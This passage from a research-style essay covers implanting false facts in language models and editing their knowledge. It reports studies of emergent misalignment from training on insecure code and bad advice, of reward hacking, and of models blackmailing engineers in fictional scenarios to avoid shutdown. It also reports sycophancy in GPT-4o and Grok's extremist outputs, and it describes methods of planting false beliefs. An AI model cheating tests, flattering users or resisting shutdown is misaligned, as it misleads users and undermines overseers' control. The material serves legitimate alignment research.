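Belief in egregiously false facts was less stable. A model fine-tuned on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but, when asked to criticise a text that stated the law, correctly called it false. The model that judged the answers discarded ambiguous ones, so the scores don't show how often a model hedged.

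### Can a probe still find the falsehood?

Slocum and colleagues first trained ordinary truth probes on statements of general knowledge. Whether models had been prompted or fine-tuned, the probes classified most of the implanted false facts as true and the real facts they replaced as false. The exceptions were the most egregious false facts. But the prompted models abandoned the same implanted facts under pressure, so such a probe is not enough to show that a model has accepted a fact.

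In a harder test, the researchers then implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller Llama model and added 20 topics they had not implanted. They trained a probe to separate truth from falsehood on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each topic. Such a probe should find any direction in the activations that distinguishes the implanted falsehoods from true statements. The probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all the false events dated after the end of the training data and three of the five dated before it.

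A probe that detects a false fact may be responding to how the researchers implanted it rather than to disbelief in the model. The synthetic documents contain more words that express surprise than ordinary web pages, and one adversarial probe relied partly on features for hypothetical situations and for how normal a text is. The model also learned the 20 true facts from synthetic documents, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

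### Effects on other beliefs and on actions

A model that accepts a new fact should also change its estimates of whatever the fact makes more or less likely. Informal experiments on two Llama models suggest that models do this unreliably. After the models were trained on false baking instructions, a probe's estimate of the probability of the false claim rose from 0.27 to 0.80 in a model with three billion weights, and from 0.09 to 0.47 in one with eight billion. The average estimate for statements that the claim would make more likely rose by 0.27 in the smaller model but fell by 0.02 in the larger one.

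In the same experiments, training on false facts made true and false statements in general harder to tell apart. In the larger model, the gap between their average probabilities fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78, depending on the false fact. But the gap also fell, to 0.75, after training on mathematics with no planted falsehoods, so some of the damage may come from training on any unusual kind of text.

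Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found a related side effect in Qwen3-8B. They asked models whether things were real or fictional, including invented ones such as "orrenite" and the "Ondari River". After synthetic document fine-tuning, models lost much of their ability to tell real things from invented ones, though their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed.

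Sutradhar and Roger therefore tried combining fine-tuning with prompting. They trained one model on documents about some 10,000 false facts, putting the relevant fact in the prompt before each document, to teach it to accept whatever fact appeared there. On simple questions about facts it had not been trained on, this model acted on the fact without citing the prompt 86% of the time, compared with 9% for the original model. It also kept most of its ability to tell real things from invented ones, but it abandoned the false fact more easily than ordinary fine-tuned models when a user challenged it.

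Models can also recall an implanted fact when asked but fail to use it during a task. Researchers at Apollo Research, who test AI models for dangerous behaviour, report in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* that this happened often with their models. Writing documents closer to the task helped. For example, a model due to work on TypeScript code learned more from documents about the legal rules for TypeScript code than from general statements about what regulators prefer. The team also left out the marker and sometimes the web pages, to make the fact more prominent. Fine-tuning did some harm here too, since one model trailed off into gibberish in 2% to 10% of its answers.

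*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026) reports a similar gap. Training a model on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed the sentiment of its answers to direct questions about these subjects, but didn't change its answers to loosely related questions or its behaviour in practical tasks. Training on conversations in which a speaker expressed liberal or conservative views did carry over to a practical task, a test of gender bias.

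These findings seem to conflict with the bakery budget and smart oven results. One difference is that a recipe has to include a temperature, so the implanted fact determines part of the answer. A fact about factory farming gives a model at most a reason to act differently, and the model can accept the fact without treating it as a reason.

### Training on stories and questions

Another approach is to train a model to use the new fact. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts with a short story explaining the change, for example that someone named Robert Sterling has become chief executive of McDonald's. The model then generates related facts it learned in earlier training, such as the company's slogan, and writes questions that require both the new fact and an old one, such as "What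 is the slogan of the company led by Robert Sterling?"

Two copies of the model then answer each question. The "teacher" sees the story c and the question q, while the "student" usually sees only the question. Training changes the student to minimise

D(p(r | c, q) ‖ p′(r | q)),

where p and p′ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to a response r, and D measures how far the student's differ from the teacher's. The student can only match the teacher by storing what the story says in its weights.

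The researchers tested this on realistic changes, such as new chief executives, and on implausible ones from MQuAKE, the multi-hop test described in the previous section. These are some results for Qwen3-32B when it answered without writing out its reasoning:

| Method | Realistic: reworded question | Realistic: consequence | Realistic: several new facts | Implausible: consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
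| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 4.3% | 15.6% | 17.6% |
| Fine-tuning on direct questions | 100% | 86.5% | 36.5% | 23.7% |
| Teacher and student, direct questions | 98.2% | 88.7% | 62.5% | 36.0% |
| Teacher and student, multi-step questions | 99.4% | 93.8% | 71.9% | 89.0% |

After plain fine-tuning, the model correctly answered questions about most consequences of a single realistic change. The new people in these examples were invented, so the model had no earlier beliefs about them to overcome. Training on multi-step questions helped most when a question combined several new facts or the new fact was implausible.

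Letting the model reason step by step in writing helped with the realistic changes but hurt with the implausible ones. On questions with several new facts, its score rose from 71.9% to 99.0%. On the implausible changes, its score fell from 89.0% to 43.6% because its reasoning identified the conflict with what it had learned before. For instance, it recalled that the American millionaire Harry Thaw had married the Indian film director Vishal Bhardwaj, then called this "fictional" and reverted to its old belief. Training the student on the teacher's reasoning as well as its answers raised the 43.6% score to 83.0%, but made the model worse at combining realistic facts.

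The story also mattered. When the teacher received a bare fact instead of a story, its reasoning sometimes included remarks that it had to go along with what the user said. A student trained on such reasoning learned to treat the fact as a temporary instruction.

The changes left the model's knowledge of neighbouring facts mostly intact. After the realistic changes, the model answered 90.4% of questions about those facts correctly, down from 97.0%. After the implausible changes, the figure fell from 96.5% to 83.3%. Gao and colleagues also saw the model apply new facts where they didn't belong.

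### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

Developers also use training to change how a model behaves, and teaching a model facts can do this indirectly. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as its developers intended. They trained models on documents that discussed whether Claude cheats in this way but contained no examples of it. The models then cheated more or less often, depending on what the documents said.

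Training on examples of bad conduct can have a much wider effect. In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. They then asked it about other things, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were harmful or malicious, including claims that AI should enslave people. The original model gave no such answers. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

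*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts two controls that help explain what the model had learned. Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The second control contained the same sort of code, so the flaws alone can't have caused the change. The difference was whether the answer deceived the person who asked for it. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one coding model from the Qwen family.

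Edits to single facts often fail to change answers that should change. Further training can have the opposite problem. Training on insecure code changed answers about power and human worth, although a flaw in a Python program implies nothing about either subject. If an engineer added 6,000 insecure functions to a conventional program, its other functions would behave as before unless they called the new ones.

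### Villains in the training text

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found that training on data other than code can also cause it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. Each set of bad advice made the model broadly misaligned, while good advice on the same subjects did not. Asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurdly wrong advice.

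Wang and colleagues got much the same result with a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests, which suggests that the bad examples do more than undo safety training. They then used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's activations before and after fine-tuning. From 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activation had increased most and amplified each in turn, much as Anthropic did with the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Ten of them strongly affected misalignment, and a "toxic persona" feature had the largest effect. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed the bad behaviour.

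These experiments suggest that the network already had a representation of a malicious character, and that training could easily make many kinds of bad answer more likely by strengthening it. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the origin of such features in four open models. They produced misalignment rates of up to 62% by amplifying single features. When they searched a million web documents for text linked to these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

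If this explanation is right, the change spreads along associations in human writing, where people who secretly harm others in one way often harm them in other ways too. It would also explain why the damage can be easy to repair, since the misaligned model hasn't lost the ability to behave normally. Wang and colleagues fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code by training the model further on about 200 harmless examples.

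Narrow training doesn't always spread like this. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers trained two small models separately on risky financial advice, bad medical advice and encouragement of extreme sports. Only one of the six resulting models became significantly misaligned, with 18% bad answers. The researchers attribute the limited spread to the ordinary conversations they had mixed into the training. Wang and colleagues likewise found that reward hacking on real coding tasks made a model more deceptive but not broadly malicious. Most of the dramatic results come from training only on bad examples, which developers would normally try to avoid.

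### A belief that didn't protect the model

Developers might hope to implant a belief that stops one bad behaviour from leading to others. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) tested this with reward hacking. The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B 103 coding problems with faulty tests and rewarded it whenever its program passed. The model learned to cheat, for example by ending the program before any test ran, and became more willing to blackmail people or frame a colleague in simulated scenarios. A prompt during training that described reward hacking as acceptable prevented this wider change. The model still cheated, but it had no reason to associate cheating with malice.

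Jose and Stastny then put the same idea into about 56,000 synthetic documents and trained the model on them before the coding problems, without the prompt. The model passed the tests of belief depth: it spoke well of reward hacking, defended its view in debate and approved of its own cheating. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents. Across separate training runs, its overall misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents.

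In another experiment, documents linking reward hacking with particular ethical views did cause the models that learned to cheat to adopt those views. Jose and Stastny conclude that synthetic documents can create a new association more reliably than they can override an old one. Before the coding problems, the two models gave similarly convincing evidence of their new beliefs. As with Abe and Bob in the steel subsidy example, the difference appeared only when they learned something else.

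In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues had more success with documents about conduct in general. After pretraining, they trained models on synthetic documents that discussed a "model spec", the developer's written account of how the model should behave. They then trained the models on examples of good behaviour. Two models that received identical examples could adopt different values if the earlier documents described different specs. The documents may have been more effective here because they came before the model's behaviour was settled.

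### How developers correct models in use

Neither of the two best-known corrections of 2025 involved finding and editing the weights responsible for a fault. On 25 April OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI first changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

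According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's manner was slightly off, but the model did well on standard tests, users in a trial liked it, and OpenAI's release process included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI could not remove the sycophancy alone, so it had to withdraw the whole update, including any improvements.

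xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, corrected its chatbot Grok by changing its instructions. In May 2025 Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects on the social network X. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and started to publish the prompts. In July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Its published instructions at the time told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. xAI deleted that line, removed posts and later blamed a further set of instructions that a software update had activated for 16 hours. Among other things, these told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and some of those posts were extremist.

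A system prompt resembles a conventional program in that people can write it, read it and delete a single line. But its lines don't have fixed effects. An instruction to match the tone of a post may produce a friendly reply to one user and a hateful one to another, and nobody can work out from the wording alone which replies it will change. The model's training determines how it responds to the instruction, so developers have to test its effect.

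By 2026 Anthropic was trying to correct conduct earlier, during training. *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at the company, reports that models from across the industry had sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Claude 4 was the first model family that Anthropic assessed for such behaviour during training, and it found the problem there too. Li, Wichers and colleagues report that training on documents about the model spec substantially reduced this kind of misconduct in their experiments. Unlike deleting a line from a prompt, this method changes what the model has learned, but developers have to apply it before the rest of the alignment training, so they can't use it as a quick repair once a fault appears.

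## What does editing show about understanding?

The results of editing suggest a simple argument that networks don't understand what they say:

1. Anyone who understands a fact will revise whatever depends on it when they learn that it has changed.
2. When developers edit a network to place the Space Needle in Paris, it often fails to revise what depends on the tower's location, such as its country.
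3. Therefore the network doesn't understand the facts it states.

People often fail to meet the standard for understanding set in the argument's first step. The argument is still tempting because most philosophers connect understanding with a grasp of how facts are related, and editing seems to test that grasp.

### People and corrected claims

People often keep relying on a claim after learning that it is false, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* (Wong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical test. Participants read in one article that someone started a fire deliberately, and in a second that lightning caused it. They then answer questions such as whether someone should be punished for the fire. This tests a ripple effect, because the right answer depends on the cause. Participants typically keep relying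 on the first account even when they remember the correction.

In *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, Connor Desai and Reimers (2018) repeated the best-known version of this test with 78 people. The participants read 15 messages about a warehouse fire. The sixth implied that carelessly stored oil paint and gas cylinders had contributed to the fire. In the thirteenth, 46 participants read that there had been no paint or gas, and 25 of these also read that the fire was arson. The researchers then asked six questions, such as what could have caused the fumes, and counted the answers that blamed paint or gas.

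The correction reduced the number of these answers. The results were about 29 times as probable if the correction had an effect as if it had none. Adding the arson explanation had no clear further effect, although an alternative explanation usually helps in such studies. The groups remembered the other details of the story about equally well.

Every group in this experiment read about the paint, so it can't show how much influence remained after the correction. In studies that include a group that never heard of the false cause, people who read a correction usually blame that cause more often than that group does, and sometimes as often as people who received no correction do.

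Psychologists once thought that people kept relying on a false claim after it was corrected because they failed to find and change the conclusions they had already drawn from it. Johnson and Seifert, in *Memory and Discredited Information*, call this the "editing problem" view. A truth maintenance system does this kind of editing using its recorded justifications. But in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, Johnson and Seifert (1994) found that people who read the correction right after the claim drew as many conclusions from the claim as people who read the correction later. The first group presumably had fewer earlier conclusions to change, so failing to change them can't be the whole explanation.

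There are now two main explanations. One is that people recall the claim but not the correction. The other is that they build a mental model of the event around the claim, so removing the claim leaves a gap unless they have another cause to replace it.

Readers might also have a good reason to keep the claim in mind, since a bare correction doesn't explain why anyone made it. Connor Desai and Reimers (2022) tested this with 365 people in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* They told some people that the false claim was a mistake and others that it was a lie, but neither explanation worked better than a plain correction. The continued influence effect was much weaker in a second story, about a van crash, so its size depends on the material.

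These readers clearly understood the story, so the first step of the argument is false as a universal rule. A weaker version is still true. People who understand a fact are more likely to revise what depends on it, so a failure to revise is some evidence that a person doesn't understand the fact.

### Which revisions are the right ones?

The second step assumes that researchers know what an edited network should revise. The philosopher W. V. Quine gave a reason to doubt that this is always clear. He compared a person's beliefs to a web. Beliefs near the centre, such as those of logic, are harder to overturn than those at the edge, but any of them can be revised. New evidence bears on the web as a whole, so a person can usually accommodate it in more than one way.

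Suppose a traveller learns that the Space Needle is in Paris. She might conclude that someone moved it, that it was always there and her photographs of Seattle are fake, or that two towers have the same name. Each conclusion would make her beliefs consistent again, but they differ on whether the tower ever stood in Seattle.

*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) lists 12 problems with defining, testing or attempting a correct edit. Several concern the choice of which other beliefs should change after an edit. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau turned out to be compatriots, both might be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. If the Moon were made of cheese, it would be unclear what the Apollo astronauts had brought back. Researchers would like to test editing methods on such central beliefs because these are the hardest to change, but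 they also know least about what should follow from changing them.

What it is rational to conclude from evidence also depends on background beliefs. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven", so even a green apple is evidence for it. If the apple is the only object someone hadn't yet seen, and all the ravens they have seen were black, the apple proves the claim, but if billions of objects remain unseen, it is extremely weak evidence. Two people who disagree about how many objects there are can therefore rationally draw different conclusions from the same apple. Similarly, a strange answer from an edited network might be a reasonable consequence of an unusual background belief, and researchers would have to find out what the network believed before the edit.

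Many consequences of a new fact are also only probable. If a newly discovered animal turns out to be a vertebrate, that should change the estimated chance that it is venomous, but even experts may disagree about how much. A person who traced every implication of each surprise would never get anything else done, so a rational agent will leave some beliefs unrevised.

The clearest failures still count despite these problems. In almost any scenario where the Space Needle is in Paris, it is also in France. Most questions in RippleEdits, the test of ripple effects described earlier, concern close consequences like this one. The second step of the argument is therefore mostly right about weight edits, but it is weaker for more remote consequences.

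### A world with known answers

To get a precise standard, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world in which they could calculate what a rational agent should believe. They took names and relations from Wikidata and made some facts depend on others. For example, a person's occupation depended on where they had studied. They generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences about this world and trained a small transformer on them. The transformer learned more than 90% of the 100,000 facts.

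The standard came from Bayesian statistics, which treats beliefs as probabilities and adjusts them to new evidence. For someone's occupation, the calculation was

P(occupation | person) = Σ P(occupation | school) × P(school | person),

where the sum runs over all the schools. Suppose 70% of one school's graduates are politicians, compared with 10% of another's. If Grace probably went to the second school, with a probability of 0.9 against 0.1 for the first, the probability that she is a politician is 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.16. If an edit raises the probability of the first school to 0.95, the result is 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.67.

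The researchers edited the network with a restricted form of fine-tuning. The table shows how often its answers matched the Bayesian ones in cases where the edit should have changed a dependent fact:

| Question | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact, such as Grace's school | 90% | 100% |
| The dependent fact, such as Grace's occupation | 97% | 1% |
| The same kind of fact about someone else | 91% | 90% |
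| A dependent fact about someone else | 98% | 98% |

This edit did very well on the usual measures, since it changed the target fact and left facts about other people unchanged, but almost none of the answers that depend on the edited fact changed as they should have.

The 1% is weaker evidence against the network than it seems. The calculation predicts Grace's occupation only from her school, although the network had also read sentences that directly stated her occupation. In the real world, someone who knew Grace was a film producer and then learned she had gone to a different university would still think she was a film producer. The network's answer is wrong in a world where school determines the odds of each occupation, but the network had to learn that rule from examples, while the researchers built it into the Bayesian model.

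The network also handled logic badly before anyone edited it. A rational agent's probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to one, but the network's average error on this was 0.22 before the edit and 0.23 after, so editing can't have caused most of it. Hase and colleagues point out that a larger model might do better, since theirs had only 83 million weights.

### Do models revise knowledge as people do?

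In *KnowledgeSmith*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied this question in 13 language models with one billion to 123 billion weights. They arranged facts in a hierarchy. For the DNA double helix, the "root" question is what it is, an "intermediate" question is how it changed molecular biology, and a "leaf" question is when scientists discovered it. Changing the root fact should affect much of what is below it, whereas changing the discovery date should affect very little.

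Luo and colleagues changed facts at each level, using either AlphaEdit or an unlearning method, which normally trains a model to forget something but here was used to replace one fact with another. AlphaEdit's changes tended to spread too far, altering related facts that should have stayed the same, while changes made by unlearning tended not to spread far enough. Models also contradicted themselves, for example by treating Paris as the capital of Germany in one context and of France in another. Facts about history were the hardest to change. The researchers conclude that models don't update different levels of knowledge as people do.

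The experiments support the claim about models better than the comparison with people. The study describes how human learners are supposed to revise a hierarchy but reports no tests on people. Its main example of human revision is Pluto, whose reclassification as a dwarf planet led to changes in textbooks and school courses. But publishers and teachers made those changes deliberately, one book and one course at a time, so the example provides little evidence about how a single person's beliefs adjust.

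The results for the three levels are also hard to interpret. The plotted accuracies for root, intermediate and leaf facts all lie between about 20% and 23.5%, below the 25% that guessing would score on the four-option questions. The study's introduction describes the problem of edits spreading too far as worse at higher levels, but its results section describes it as worse at lower levels. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that edits leave models inconsistent, but poor evidence about how this varies with the level of a fact.

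### Being edited and being told

Even if the first two steps were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because an edit isn't a normal way to learn something. Suppose a surgeon rewired a few of a patient's synapses so that she answered "Paris" when asked where the Space Needle was, but she still planned to see it on a trip to Seattle. We would conclude that the operation had changed one of her answers and little else, not that she had never understood where the Space Needle was. ROME and similar methods resemble this operation. Ren and colleagues found that a model could no longer do mathematics after 100 edits, which looked more like an injury than a failure to think something through.

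The comparison works less well for fine-tuning, since a network learned everything it knows through similar training. If it fails to connect a new fact learned this way to what it already knows, the failure is stronger evidence about how it learns. But Hase and colleagues doubt that even fine-tuning uses any ability the network has to revise its beliefs. The network's training text and the human ratings used later don't change, so neither stage requires it to revise its beliefs as the world changes. A few more training steps on a sentence about the Space Needle may only make one continuation more likely. Some evidence against this view comes from Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and colleagues, who found that models sometimes learn more during fine-tuning from data that has proved more informative.

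The closest equivalent to telling a person is to let the model read the new fact and reason about it. Models often do much better this way, as the RippleEdits results for prompts showed, but they still make mistakes. *AGM-Bench* (2026) gave seven language models new and sometimes contradictory information in 2,400 artificial scenarios, and judged their responses by the AGM theory of belief revision. The models usually accepted the new information and avoided contradictions, but they often changed more than they needed to and gave up beliefs that the new information didn't affect.

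After several revisions in a row, they also kept information that a later message had withdrawn. Readers of the warehouse story made the same mistake, although the two tests are too different to compare their error rates. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 handled single revisions better than ordinary chat models, but got worse faster as the revisions continued. Both date from early 2025, so newer models may do better.

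### The database that revises perfectly

Consistent revision does not seem to be enough for understanding. When the administrator of the small family database described earlier changed Ben's parent, every answer about siblings was immediately correct. Yet few people would say that the database understands what a parent is, since, like the table of capitals, it would work just as well with meaningless codes.

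A defender of the argument could reply that the database revises only what its programmers wrote rules for, and that understanding requires a system to find consequences for itself across many subjects. That requirement is reasonable, but it concerns the range and origin of a system's connections as well as whether it revises correctly. By that standard, a network that finds most consequences of a new fact in its prompt could understand more than the database, even though it makes more mistakes.

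### Are there beliefs to revise?

The argument also treats a failed edit as a failure to revise a belief, so it matters whether language models have beliefs. Some philosophers think they do. Millière and Buckner describe an argument by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever that starts from the observation that chatbots answer questions. Cappelen and Dever hold that answering a question makes sense only as the act of something with beliefs and intentions, so anyone who accepts that chatbots answer questions has reason to accept that they have beliefs. Thomas Hofweber and colleagues argue instead that fine-tuning a model to make true and consistent claims is enough to give it beliefs of its own.

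Sceptics reply that talk of a chatbot's beliefs is at best a useful fiction. Jacob Andreas objects more specifically that a language model simulates the many people who wrote its training text, and that beliefs belong only to the writer it is simulating at the moment. An edit might then change one simulated writer's beliefs but not the others', which would explain why a new answer appears in only some contexts. Other researchers treat models as stores of information and hold that developers must keep the contents consistent, as they would with a database.

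In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue that language models have robust internal representations of the world, but that beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act. Models' behaviour in games suggests that they can make and follow plans, but Goldstein and Levinstein don't consider this evidence decisive.

Daniel Herrmann and Levinstein propose that an internal state should count as a belief only if it tends to be accurate, fits with the model's other beliefs, works the same way across subjects and guides what the model does. An edited model that names Paris in a quiz but sends tourists to Seattle to see the tower fails at least the second and fourth conditions. Many people would sometimes fail them too. Friedman and Duede mention the view that human beliefs are fragmented, with different fragments active in different situations. One example may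 be a person who knows that lightning caused a fire but still wants to punish someone for it.

Measuring how strongly a model believes something is also difficult because its confidence can appear in two ways. It can show 80% confidence by giving the word "Paris" a probability of 0.8, or by giving the answer "Paris, I am 80% sure" a probability near 1. Most editing methods adjust the word's probability, which may not change the confidence stated in the answer.

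The sceptical views don't make failed edits evidence against understanding. If models have no beliefs, a failed edit can't show that they revise beliefs badly, and anyone who denies that they understand needs a different reason. If they do have beliefs, a failed edit alone doesn't reveal the cause. Hase and colleagues point out that it could be the editing method, a limited ability to stay consistent, or a model that is imitating its training text instead of trying to be consistent.

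### How connected a fact is

Editing is better suited to the narrower question of how closely one piece of a network's knowledge is connected to the rest. Researchers can edit a fact, check which other answers change, and compare the results with those of the unedited model when its prompt states the same fact. Suppose the model says that the Space Needle is in France when the prompt states that the tower has moved to Paris, but not after an edit to the same effect. The model evidently knows where Paris is and can combine the two facts, so the fault lies in how the edit stored the new location or in how the network retrieves it. If the model fails in both cases, it may lack the connection altogether.

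This works only with precautions. Researchers need to know how the model answered before the edit, as the errors in the artificial world show. They also have to separate real consequences from accidental ones. An edit that moves Pike Place Market to Paris along with the tower shows that the two have similar keys, not that the network treats one location as dependent on the other. If several editing methods produce the same pattern, the pattern is more likely to reflect the network than the method.

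An old answer that returns after an edit is harder to interpret. Research on people suggests that a false claim may last longer when it is well connected to other information. According to *Did he or didn't he?* (2025), withdrawn claims about a person's behaviour still affect readers' impressions of that person in some studies but not in others. One explanation is that a claim persists only if it fits with the other information. In the warehouse story, paint and gas explain the fumes and explosions, whereas a claim about one action in a list of unrelated actions does not explain the others.

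Similarly, if a network is edited to place the Space Needle outside Seattle, the old answer may return because many of the network's other facts support it. The failed edit would then suggest that the network had connected the original fact well to others. But the old answer could also return because the network had stored it separately in several places. To tell which, researchers could change the supporting facts too and check whether the old answer still returned.
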